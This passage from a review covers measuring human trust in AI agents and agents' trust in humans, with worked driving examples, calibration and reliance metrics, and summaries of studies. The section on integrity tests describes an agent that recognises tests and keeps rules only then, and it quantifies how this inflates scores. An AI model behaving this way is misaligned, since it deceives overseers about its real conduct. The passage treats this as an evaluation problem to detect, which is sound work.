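In *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023) focus on satisficing, or settling for what is good enough, which here means the minimum trust a team needs to get on with its mission. Each member, human or robot, keeps estimates of its teammates' capability, predictability and integrity, and the relevant estimates have to reach a threshold before the mission can proceed effectively. For instance, a robot might need a higher estimate of a teammate's integrity before it expects the teammate to do a task acceptably.

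Hunt and colleagues' working hypothesis is that trust across the whole team is only as high as its weakest component. But if a task involves only some members, only the trust between those members has to be sufficient. They also describe a search task for people and wheeled robots that researchers could use to test the idea.

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) stresses that the trust a team needs changes during a mission. A person and a robot may trust each other enough for a routine search but not for a morally sensitive decision. Webb and Hunt suggest that the team can raise trust, dampen it if the robot is becoming a poor match for the task, or lower the amount of trust required by giving a human more control of the robot.

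Trust can be sufficient without being appropriate. Suppose the rule for Ruth's car is that she should hand over to the agent whenever her trust in it is at least 0.6. Her trust of 0.7 is always sufficient, so the agent drives everywhere, including in fog, and she completes only 70 per cent of her stretches safely. The rule should also require the agent's trustworthiness to be at least 0.6. Webb and Hunt seem to have something like this in mind when they include dampening trust among the responses, since a team that cared only about having enough trust would have no reason to reduce it.

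Unlike matching, satisficing does identify teams that can't do their job because the teammates rightly distrust each other. Lowering the requirement is also a useful option, because it changes neither the trustor's belief nor the trustee. In fog, for example, Ruth might steer while the agent only keeps the distance to the car in front, a smaller task that it may do well enough.

### Right by luck

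Suppose a fourth driver, Nils, trusts the agent at 0.9 on clear roads because it has a pleasant voice. His trust is exactly right there, so it satisfies every rule discussed so far. Then a faulty update reduces the agent's trustworthiness on clear roads to 0.5. Nils's trust stays at 0.9 because the voice hasn't changed.

His trust was unwarranted even before the update, by the definition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021). In that account, a person trusts an AI model to uphold a contract, which is any specific behaviour expected of it, such as driving safely on clear roads. The model is trustworthy if it can uphold the contract. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which means that changing the model's capability could, at least in theory, change the person's trust.

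Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model with an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together because a well-funded developer can afford both, so a user who judges a model by its interface will often be right. But the interface does not make the model accurate, and if the model got worse, the user's trust would stay the same. They also cite a study by Ghassemi and others in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing the doctors' accuracy.

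Unwarranted trust in a trustworthy model does no immediate harm because, according to Jacovi and colleagues, the model will do what it is trusted to do. Mehrotra and colleagues agree that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, and also give the example of an attractive website. The danger is that if the model's trustworthiness changes, nothing makes the trust change with it.

Warranted trust can rest on different kinds of evidence. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when users understand how the model reasons and find that it reasons as they would expect. They call it extrinsic when it comes from the model's behaviour, including its test results. How far a test can warrant extrinsic trust depends on what the test covers. If Ruth trusts the agent because it passed an examination on a dry track, her trust may be warranted for clear roads, but it is not warranted for fog,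 because the agent would have passed however badly it drove in fog.

#### The manipulation test

Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for warranted trust in three steps:

1. Measure how much the person trusts the model.
2. Change the model's real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle (a stand-in that always gives the right answer).
3. Measure the person's trust again.

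The more a person's trust changes when the agent's trustworthiness changes, the more of that trust is warranted. Suppose researchers reduced the agent's trustworthiness from 0.9 to 0.5 in a driving simulator, and Nils's trust fell only from 0.9 to 0.8. His trust would have fallen by a quarter as much as the agent's trustworthiness.

The procedure needs several safeguards that Jacovi and colleagues do not spell out. Nils needs enough time with the altered agent to notice the difference, because otherwise his steady trust may show only that he lacks information. The researchers must also keep everything else the same, including the voice and the display. If they tell him that they have made the agent worse, the announcement itself may lower his trust, so they should check whether it has the same effect when the agent is unaltered. They also need a comparison group whose agent stays the same,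 since trust may change as people get used to a car.

The test can expose trust that varies with the agent's trustworthiness only by coincidence, which a check of resolution would miss. A driver might correctly trust the agent at 0.9 on clear roads and 0.5 in fog, but trust it less in fog only because fog frightens her and would make her trust any machine less. If the manufacturer fitted a radar that raised the agent's trustworthiness in fog to 0.9, she would still trust the agent at 0.5 there.

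Warranted trust can still be at the wrong level. Omar's trust may respond to everything the agent does and still be 0.1 too low. Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted trust as equivalent to calibrated trust, but calibration depends on whether the level is right, not on what produces the trust, as warrant does. Their definition also requires only that trust would change if trustworthiness changed, in either direction. Taken literally, it would count Jan's trust as warranted, even though he trusts the agent more when it drives worse. An evaluator should require trust to move in the same direction as trustworthiness and check the level of trust separately.

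#### When the trustee is a person

Jacovi and colleagues restrict their definition to people's trust in AI. They say sociologists call trust between people justified if the trustee did not betray it. They think capability and intention are not always enough to make a person trustworthy, because chance can interfere, as when someone who is able and willing to keep a promise catches a cold. An AI model, by contrast, has no real intentions, and its capabilities are well defined.

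They do not discuss the case where the agent is the trustor, but their reasons would exclude it too, since the driver has intentions and can catch a cold. The exclusion seems unnecessary if trustworthiness is a disposition, because we can still ask whether the agent would trust her less if her disposition changed. If the agent rates her trustworthiness at 0.9 because she bought an expensive car, the rating may be correct, but it would stay the same if she started driving drunk.

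This direction is easier to test in one respect. Researchers can't safely make a driver worse on a real road, but they can feed the agent recordings of good and bad driving and see whether its estimate changes. They can also start the agent from the same state each time, which is impossible with a person.

### Good reasons for trusting

Philosophers distinguish being right about someone from having good reasons to trust them. In Carolyn McLeod's article *Trust* for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, trust is well-grounded if the trustee is trustworthy, and justified if the trust is rational, for instance because the trustor has good evidence. Before the update, Nils's trust was well-grounded but not justified. Well-grounded trust is close to what the formal account calls appropriate trust, but only appropriate trust comes in degrees.

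Internalists and externalists disagree about what justifies trust. Internalists hold that the trustor must have access to the reasons for it. McLeod's example is Russell Hardin, who describes a rational trustor as roughly estimating how trustworthy someone is and correcting the estimate as new evidence comes in. Externalists look at what caused the trust, and some hold that it is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the trustor can't explain that process. An experienced driver may sense from tiny movements of the steering wheel that the agent is struggling, without knowing how she can tell. An externalist can call her reduced trust justified, but many internalists would want her to be able to give a reason.

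McLeod notes that externalism conflicts with the common-sense idea that we ought to be able to justify trust that makes us seriously vulnerable. The same might be said of an agent's distrust when it affects a person. A model might reliably predict which drivers will ignore instructions, even if no one understands how it does so. That could satisfy an externalist, but a driver it rated as untrustworthy could reasonably ask for an explanation.

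Trust can match trustworthiness by luck even when the person has good reasons for it. Suppose a driver reads what she thinks is her agent's safety log, finds 450 safe stretches out of 500, and concludes that the agent's trustworthiness is 0.9. The garage has mixed up the logs, and this one belongs to another car whose agent happens to be equally good. Her conclusion is correct and well reasoned. But if her own agent got worse, the log wouldn't change, so at first her trust wouldn't either. The manipulation test would reveal this problem, but asking about her reasons would not.

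Some philosophers analyse cases like this by treating trust as a performance, like shooting an arrow. A skilled archer's arrow may be blown off course by one gust and back on course by another. The shot was skilful and hit the target, but it hit because of the second gust rather than the archer's skill. Likewise, the driver with the wrong log trusts competently and successfully, but her success isn't due to her competence.

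Baier's test, which McLeod also discusses, is whether trust would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on to keep it going. Suppose the manufacturer chose the pleasant voice because trials had shown that it made drivers overlook mistakes. Nils would probably trust the agent less if he found out. Baier meant this as a moral test, and it adds to the causal one by checking whether someone is sustaining the trust in a way that depends on concealment.

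Onora O'Neill, as quoted by Mehrotra and colleagues, holds that trust is well placed only when it comes from "those who understand what is proposed" and can refuse or choose accordingly. A delivery driver whose employer forbids him to switch the agent off may have an accurate belief about it, but by this standard his trust is not well placed because he can't refuse to use it. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore classify well-placed trust under intentions rather than beliefs. An evaluator who adopts O'Neill's standard has to examine the driver's working conditions as well as his beliefs.

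Trust can also be useful without being accurate. McLeod mentions patients who trust emergency doctors because it keeps them calm in a situation they can't control. Philosophers disagree about whether such benefits can make trust rational. In the formal account, they don't count toward making trust appropriate, because comfort doesn't make a belief true. The exception is trust that makes the trustee more trustworthy, as when parents lend a teenager the car hoping to encourage responsibility. The evaluator then has to say whether they are comparing the parents' trust with the teenager's trustworthiness before or after the loan.

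Researchers use "justified" in different senses. For McLeod, it concerns whether trust is rational. Mehrotra and colleagues call trust justified when the person's behaviour is appropriate given how trustworthy the agent is, and the sociologists described by Jacovi and colleagues use the word for trust that turned out well. A person's trust could be justified in one sense but not in another, so an evaluator who reads that a group's trust was justified should find out what the researchers checked.

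### Reasonable but mistaken trust

Trust can also fit the evidence and still be wrong. Suppose a driver has no idea how well the agent drives in fog and estimates it by Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation. After s safe stretches out of n, her estimate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If her first five foggy stretches all go safely, she will trust the agent at 6/7, or about 0.86. Its trustworthiness in fog is 0.5, so she overtrusts it by 0.36. About 1 in 32 drivers would have five safe stretches in a row, and they could all overtrust the agent this much without having reasoned badly.

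Which standard the drivers' trust should meet depends on why one is asking. A designer should want trust to match trustworthiness and to be caused by it. The 100 drivers are in danger in fog no matter how sensible they have been, and the designer can help by telling them how the agent performs there. When reasonable trust turns out to be mistaken, the available evidence was often misleading or too thin, and the designer has some control over that evidence. Trust that is right by luck isn't enough for a designer either, because the agent's next update may make it wrong.

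Anyone judging the trustor, such as an accident investigator deciding whether a driver was careless, should ask what the driver had reason to believe. If one of the 100 drivers hands over control in fog and crashes, she has made a reasonable mistake as long as she had no other warning. Nils was careless to rely on a voice, even while the agent was driving well and his trust was correct.

When the agent rates the driver, any carelessness in the rating comes from the agent's designers. Suppose it gives a driver a trustworthiness of 0.4 because of her postcode, and she follows only 40 per cent of its instructions. The rating matches her behaviour, but she still has grounds for complaint, because it would stay at 0.4 however much she improved.

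## Measuring an agent's trustworthiness and the human's trust in it

A tolerance such as 0.1 is meaningful only if trust and trustworthiness are measured on the same scale. If a driver rates her trust in the car's agent at 5.5 out of 7, and the agent drives safely on 90 per cent of foggy stretches, an evaluator can't subtract one number from the other. To measure her trust, the evaluator can give her a questionnaire, ask her how probable it is that the agent will drive safely, or watch what she does. Only the probability can be compared directly with the agent's success rate.

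### Asking drivers and watching them

In a typical trust questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can rely on this system". The questionnaire can cover matters that have no success rate, such as whether a driver thinks the manufacturer had her interests in mind. However, its scores can't be read as expected success rates. A score of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 converts to (5.5 − 1) / 6 = 0.75, but a driver with that score does not necessarily expect the agent to succeed 75 per cent of the time. The questionnaire can therefore show that her trust rose after an update, but not that it is now too high.

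Questionnaire scores also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its advice was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. They point out that someone may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

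Asking for a probability avoids the problem of scale. The evaluator might ask, "Out of the next 100 foggy stretches, how many will the agent drive safely?" If the driver answers 75, her trust is 0.75 for that task. The answer covers only what the question mentions, so the evaluator needs another question to learn whether she expects the agent to report its own mistakes. People may also round their answers or give them carelessly, since the answers have no consequences for them.

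A payment can give the driver a reason to estimate carefully. Suppose she states a probability p that the agent will drive the next stretch safely, and the evaluator pays her 1 − (p − o)² dollars, where o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is 0.75, stating 0.75 earns her about 81 cents on average, while stating 1 earns her 75 cents. Any answer other than her real belief lowers her expected payment.

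Behaviour shows what the driver does when something is at stake, but gives only a rough idea of her trust. If she thinks she drives safely 75 per cent of the time and hands over to the agent, her trust is presumably above 0.75. It could be 0.76 or 0.99, or she may have handed over only because she was tired. In a simulator, the evaluator could narrow the range by offering her a prize and letting her choose how to win it: she can bet that the agent will drive the next stretch safely, or that she will draw a red ball from an urn. If she bets on the agent when 70 of the 100 balls are red but on the urn when 80 are, her trust lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Her tiredness and her opinion of her own driving no longer matter, because she isn't deciding who drives.

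### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Most experiments on AI advice record decisions rather than probabilities. Sixteen of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measures whether the advice changed people's decisions. A driver who agrees with the agent 90 per cent of the time may have reached the same conclusions before she looked at the display.

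Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people to decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. In an invented example, a driver in a simulator judges 100 times whether the neighbouring lane is clear. After each judgement she sees the agent's advice and judges again:

| First judgement | Agent's advice | Final judgement | Cases | Outcome |
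|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Incorrect AI reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because one can't tell which of them the person relied on. That leaves 30 cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of her own mistakes that the driver corrected when the agent gave her the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of her right answers that she kept when the agent's advice was wrong:

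RAIR = 12 / (12 + 8) = 0.60

RSR = 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40

The two figures add up to 1 because the driver switched to the agent's answer in the same 60 per cent of disagreements whether the agent was right (12 out of 20) or wrong (6 out of 10). Switching at random 60 per cent of the time would give the same scores on average. Always following the agent gives an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and never following it gives the reverse, so the sum has to exceed 1 before we can say that she distinguishes good advice from bad.

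Her accuracy doesn't show this, since it rose from 74 per cent before the advice to 80 per cent after it because the agent was right in two thirds of their disagreements. Suppose a second driver has the same first judgements and the same RAIR, but gives in to wrong advice only one time in ten (an RSR of 0.9). His final accuracy is 85 per cent, slightly better than the agent's 84 per cent.

Explanations can also make the overall figures misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of trials without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice,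 so the study gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

A low RSR isn't always a mistake. Schemmer and colleagues designed their measures for AI whose errors follow a pattern people can learn. If the errors are random, people can't tell which advice is wrong, so they do best to follow either themselves or the agent, whichever is right more often. The first driver would then have an RSR of zero if she always followed the agent, but she would get 84 per cent right, which is better than her 80 per cent. An evaluator should check whether she had any way of spotting the bad advice before criticising her.

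The measures also need a lot of data. The first driver's RSR comes from only ten cases, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. A better agent would give her fewer chances to reject wrong advice, so the experiment would have to be longer.

Researchers also disagree about the cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. In their review, Raees and Papangelis identify ten studies that take what they call the traditional view, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. On that view, the first driver over-relied in 12 of the 16 cases where the agent was wrong, including six that she would have got wrong without it. An evaluator can't compare over-reliance rates from different experiments without checking which cases each rate includes.

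Even with enough data, RAIR and RSR measure reliance, not trust. The first driver may know that the agent is right 84 per cent of the time but be unable to tell when it is right. An evaluator who wants to compare her trust with the agent's trustworthiness should also ask her at each step for the probability that the agent is right. Who took part also matters. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. People with no stake in a task may rely on advice differently from a driver who could be hurt.

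### How many trials are enough?

On the agent's side, the evaluator can count successes. Suppose the agent drives safely on 18 of 20 foggy test stretches. The observed rate is 0.9, but with so few trials the 95 per cent interval is wide. One standard formula for it is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. The evaluator therefore can't conclude that a driver whose trust in the agent is 0.75 undertrusts it.

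If the agent succeeds on 36 stretches out of 40, the interval narrows to about 0.77 to 0.96, and a trust of 0.75 is now too low. Showing that a trust of 0.85 is too low takes about 200 trials at the same success rate, because 0.85 is closer to the observed rate. Rare failures take even more trials to measure. After n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. A hospital that wants to show that its medication system makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 recommendations therefore needs about 3,000 consecutive recommendations without a serious error.

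These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the agent will meet in use. Twenty stretches driven on one morning have the same fog and perhaps the same roadworks, so they provide less information than twenty stretches driven on different days. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, mention overlap between a model's training and test data as another common pitfall. If the agent trained on the test roads, the result may greatly overstate its performance on other roads, however many trials there are.

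### A score belongs to a task

An agent's success rate falls, sometimes steeply, as tasks get harder or longer. Suppose an agent carries out each step of a repair correctly 99 times in 100, and one wrong step ruins the job. It will complete about half of its 69-step jobs, but to complete 80 per cent of its jobs, it needs jobs of no more than 22 steps. A manufacturer could truthfully report that the agent can do 69-step repairs half the time, but a garage that needs four successes out of five should trust it only with jobs less than a third as long.

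An agent's score can differ greatly between two sets of questions on the same subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-4o mini 5,000 trivia questions, and it answered 85 per cent correctly. They then chose 336 questions spread evenly across the model's levels of confidence, including many it was unsure about, and it answered only 63 per cent of the 336 correctly. Someone who trusts the model at 0.85 trusts it appropriately on the first set but overtrusts it by 0.22 on the second. Both sets are trivia, so naming only the subject doesn't specify the task τ closely enough.

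### Integrity and the problem of tests

An agent's success rate doesn't measure its integrity unless integrity is part of what counts as success. For example, a driver who runs red lights to reach the hospital has succeeded if success only means arriving. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues cite Malle's five elements of trustworthiness: competence, reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity. They reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that even this research often stressed technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations.

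When choosing a measure, it helps to use the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's distinction between the values designers intend a system to serve, the values they succeed in building into it, and the values it realises in practice. A manufacturer's statement that its agent puts safety first is evidence only of the first kind. To measure what happens in practice, an evaluator needs situations where the agent would benefit from breaking a rule. The evaluator could, for example, make the agent late for an appointment and count how often it speeds, or arrange a near miss and compare the agent's report with the sensor log. If the agent is never late, it has no reason to speed, so keeping to the limit in every trial is weak evidence of how it behaves under pressure.

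Such trials are less informative if the agent can tell that they are trials. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only while the test was running. Engineers programmed that difference in behaviour, but a language model might learn a similar one in training without anyone intending it, if test questions look different from ordinary requests.

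The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent recognises a test with probability d, keeps the rules with probability q when it recognises one, and keeps them with probability r otherwise. Then

rate in tests = dq + (1 − d)r

Suppose an agent recognises a test with probability d = 0.9, and keeps the rules with probability q = 1 when it thinks it is being tested and r = 0.6 when it does not. It will keep the rules in 96 per cent of tests but only 60 per cent of the time in ordinary use, assuming it never mistakes ordinary use for a test. Running more tests does not correct the error, because after 1,000 tests the interval would be about 0.95 to 0.97, which still excludes the rate in ordinary use. The evaluator has to lower d by making tests harder to recognise, or measure r directly by sampling records of ordinary trips.

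If an agent behaves differently when it is being tested, the tests may misjudge its integrity but still measure its ability accurately. A self-driving car, for example, has little to gain by driving worse when no one is checking, but it may save time by speeding. So if the car keeps its lane as well in use as it did in tests, that doesn't show that the tests of its integrity are equally sound.

### What people believe about language models

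Steyvers and colleagues measured people's trust in language models and the models' accuracy on the same scale, as probabilities. Their 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and an explanation of it, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

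The researchers also recorded a probability from the language model, which the participants could not see. A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might produce next, and these can serve as a measure of its confidence in an answer. In the formal account, this confidence is like the agent's belief about its own trustworthiness, B_a(TW_a(h)), and the participants' estimates are the human's belief, B_h(TW_a(h)). The researchers could therefore compare both beliefs with the facts.

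It used two measures, the expected calibration error, which measures calibration, and the area under the curve (AUC), which is closer to a measure of resolution. To calculate the expected calibration error, one sorts the estimates into bands, such as 0.8 to 1, and finds the difference in each band between the average estimate and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of estimates in each band. If people give 0.9 to answers that are right 60 per cent of the time, the error in that band is 0.3. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

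| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: people | AUC: model | AUC: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were hardly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Steyvers and colleagues report that they consistently overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right, but the explanations didn't convey those probabilities.

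Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. A participant who knew how well GPT-4o mini does on trivia in general would have expected it to get 85 per cent right, and would have seemed overconfident on the selected questions, where it scored 63 per cent. That explanation doesn't work for PaLM 2, which got 51 per cent of the full set and 50 per cent of the selected questions right. People's calibration error was largest for that model. The choice of questions also doesn't explain the low AUC, since people and models faced the same ones.

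The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had altered to vary in length and in opening words, such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with the stated confidence, as they should. But longer explanations also raised their estimates without improving their judgement. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements without reasons.

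Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence, by keeping only the estimates people had made when the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, people's calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 and their AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, calibration error still improved to 0.203 and AUC to 0.649.

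Better trust did not lead to better decisions. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. An evaluator would have had to measure both trust and final accuracy to see that only trust had improved.

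All three models are now old, so the size of the errors may be different in current models. The finding about length is more likely to hold, because it concerns how people read.

### How people read cues

People can't observe an agent's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, which correspond to the manifesta of the earlier account. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in its trustworthiness assessment model. The system provides cues, which the person must detect and then use to judge how trustworthy the system is. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), the model draws on Funder's 1995 Realistic Accuracy Model.

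Actual trustworthiness in this model depends on the person's standards as well as the system's characteristics. If one driver wants a warning about every vehicle within 50 metres and another wants only urgent warnings, the same agent is not equally trustworthy for both. The notation for trustworthiness, TW_y(x), therefore includes the trustor, x. An evaluator has to determine what a driver counts as success before measuring how often the agent achieves it.

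*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), following an earlier paper by Schlicker and Langer, explains that how accurately people judge an agent's trustworthiness depends on how valid the cues are and how people use them. A driver may overtrust the agent in fog because the display looks the same in all weathers and gives her no valid cue. The display may instead show an amber light that she never notices, or she may notice the light and think it is about fuel. Her trust is equally wrong in all three cases, but a brighter light would help only in the second.

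People may also use cues that have little to do with the agent's quality, like the pleasant voice that Nils relied on. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls the conspicuous ones "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues". Explanation length seems to have been such a cue for participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

An evaluator can measure each link in this chain separately. They can check a cue's validity by comparing it with the agent's successes over many trials, and check whether drivers detect it by asking them afterwards what the display showed. They can test whether drivers use the cue by changing it while the agent stays the same and seeing whether trust changes. If the driver's only information about the agent comes from a single cue and the relations are roughly linear, the correlations multiply. A cue that correlates at 0.8 with the agent's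 trustworthiness and at 0.5 with the driver's trust produces a correlation of 0.4 between trust and trustworthiness. Making the cue perfectly valid would raise this to 0.5, and getting the driver to follow the existing cue perfectly would raise it to 0.8.

The most direct cue to an agent's trustworthiness is its success rate, though this is valid only for the task it comes from. In a 2008 experiment by Wang and colleagues, described in Mehrotra and colleagues' review of appropriate trust, people who knew the reliability of a combat identification aid trusted it more, and relied on it more, than people who did not.

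## Estimating how trustworthy a human is, and the agent's trust in the human

An evaluator can test a car's agent on 1,000 foggy stretches of road, but testing a driver this way is harder because she gets tired, learns from the early stretches and may refuse to do the rest. The agent is in a worse position than the evaluator to judge her, because it usually has only the trips they have made together and needs to estimate how trustworthy she is before the next bend.

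*Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023) describes how an agent could estimate how trustworthy a person is. The agent's designers choose which qualities matter and which signs reveal them. The agent watches for those signs and combines them with what it knows about the circumstances to form beliefs about the person's competence and willingness. It then predicts what the person will do, makes a decision, and revises its beliefs based on the result.

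They also include a belief about dependence, which is how much one teammate needs another for the task. A rescue robot might go to help a firefighter it considers perfectly competent, because he is trapped and can't get out alone. The robot's decision changes even though its trust in him stays the same.

### Matching capabilities to tasks

In the 2021 model by Azevedo-Sá and colleagues, an agent's trust in a person depends on whether the person's capabilities meet the task's requirements. Ali and colleagues used the same idea in 2022 to divide tasks between people and robots. The following is a simplified version of such a model, with invented numbers.

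Capabilities and requirements share a scale from 0 to 1, so a driver with a skill of 0.7 can do any task that requires a skill of up to 0.7. The agent doesn't know her skill exactly. It believes that it lies somewhere between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, with every value in between equally likely. If a task requires r, and r is within these limits, the probability that she is skilled enough is

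(u − r) / (u − l)

Suppose the agent estimates that the driver's skill is between 0.4 and 0.9, and holding the lane in fog requires 0.6. The probability that she is skilled enough is then 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The task also requires an attention level of 0.5, and the agent estimates hers is between 0.3 and 0.8, so the probability that she is attentive enough is also 0.6. If the two capabilities are independent, the agent's trust in her for this task is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

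Now she holds the lane. The agent concludes that her skill is at least 0.6 and her attention at least 0.5, so its trust in her for this task rises to 1. Its trust also rises for tasks she has not tried, for example from 0.18 to 0.5 for one that requires a skill of 0.75 and the same attention. The main advantage of putting capabilities and requirements on one scale is that the agent can apply what it learns from one task to another, which it can't do with a plain success rate.

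A failure is harder to interpret because it shows that she lacked skill or attention, but not which. The probability that her skill was sufficient and the probability that her attention was sufficient each fall from 0.6 to 0.375. To find out more, the agent would have to watch her do a task that demands only one of them.

Taken literally, this version would also reduce the agent's trust in her for the same task to zero after one failure, so the agent might never let a good driver drive again after a single mistake caused by a sneeze. A more realistic version allows for luck. Suppose the probability that she is capable of the task is 0.6, and that capable drivers succeed 90 per cent of the time and other drivers 50 per cent. The agent's trust in her is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A success raises it to 0.79 and a failure lowers it to 0.59. The failure has the larger effect because the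 agent expected a success.

But the agent learns only from what it lets her do. If it leaves drivers in control only when its trust is at least 0.7, one failure is enough for it to take over in fog from then on. It never sees her drive in fog again, so its trust stays at 0.59 whether or not she is capable. A designer could avoid this by having the agent let her do easier or safer tasks that draw on the same capabilities.

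Centeio Jorge notes that such models account only for capabilities. An agent using one would treat a driver who ignored its instruction because she was late for work as if she had been unable to follow it.

### Looking for signs in a supermarket

*How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) studied which signs an agent could use to estimate a human's trustworthiness. In the study, 54 people played a ten-minute online game set in a supermarket. Two agents, X and Z, each asked for a product. The participant chose one of them to help, searched the aisles and brought the product back. Participants could also give up, or lie by pressing "Collected" without having the product. Delivering the product earned the participant and the team ten points each. If the participant lied, they still earned ten points, but the team lost five. If they gave up, they and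 the team each lost five.

The researchers used four groups to create differences in ability, benevolence and integrity. People in the ability group could see every product from a distance. Those in the benevolence group had to imagine that X was a friend, and X had the same colour as their own figure and chatted in a friendlier way. Those in the integrity group had to imagine that they had a temporary job that paid according to their personal score. The fourth group played the ordinary game.

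The manipulations had less effect than the researchers had hoped. People who imagined X as a friend rated their own benevolence towards it at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 3.6 in the ordinary game, but their actions hardly favoured X more. The ability group took about 28 per cent less time per product, though the data were also compatible with no difference. The researchers say the attempt to vary integrity failed because very few people lied or gave up.

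Participants' overall ratings of their own trustworthiness correlated at 0.5 with the share of X's requests that they fulfilled. The correlations between each quality and its supposed signs were weaker, at 0.3 for benevolence and no more than 0.2 for any sign of ability or integrity.

Some of the stronger correlations in the study follow from how the measures were defined. The share of X's requests that people fulfilled had a correlation of 0.8 with how much they favoured X, but helping Z counted as turning X down, so the two measures were almost bound to correlate. People who worked faster also completed more tasks for X, as expected when everyone had ten minutes. People who took more steps per product than they needed fulfilled a somewhat larger share of X's requests, even though extra steps were supposed to be a sign of low ability.

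Centeio Jorge later preferred competence and willingness in large part because of the answers to a question about people's goals, which the researchers added after a pilot with four participants. Of the other 50 participants, 39 said they had tried to collect as many products as possible and 34 said they had tried to be fast. Products that looked easy to find were a goal for 26, and products close by for 25. Only two said they had set out to help X in particular. The researchers concluded that people mainly weighed effort against reward.

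This is weak evidence that benevolence and integrity don't matter. A game that awards points for products will make most people want them, and some participants said they didn't see the agents as teammates. Integrity hardly varied, so it couldn't have predicted anything in this game, even if it matters elsewhere.

An agent that considered only effort and points would have predicted far more lying than there was. A participant could have stood still, pressed "Help" and "Collected" in turn, and earned ten points each time. Sixteen people said they had tried to maximise their personal score, yet very few participants lied. They may have been honest, or they may have felt watched because the experimenter was on a call with them.

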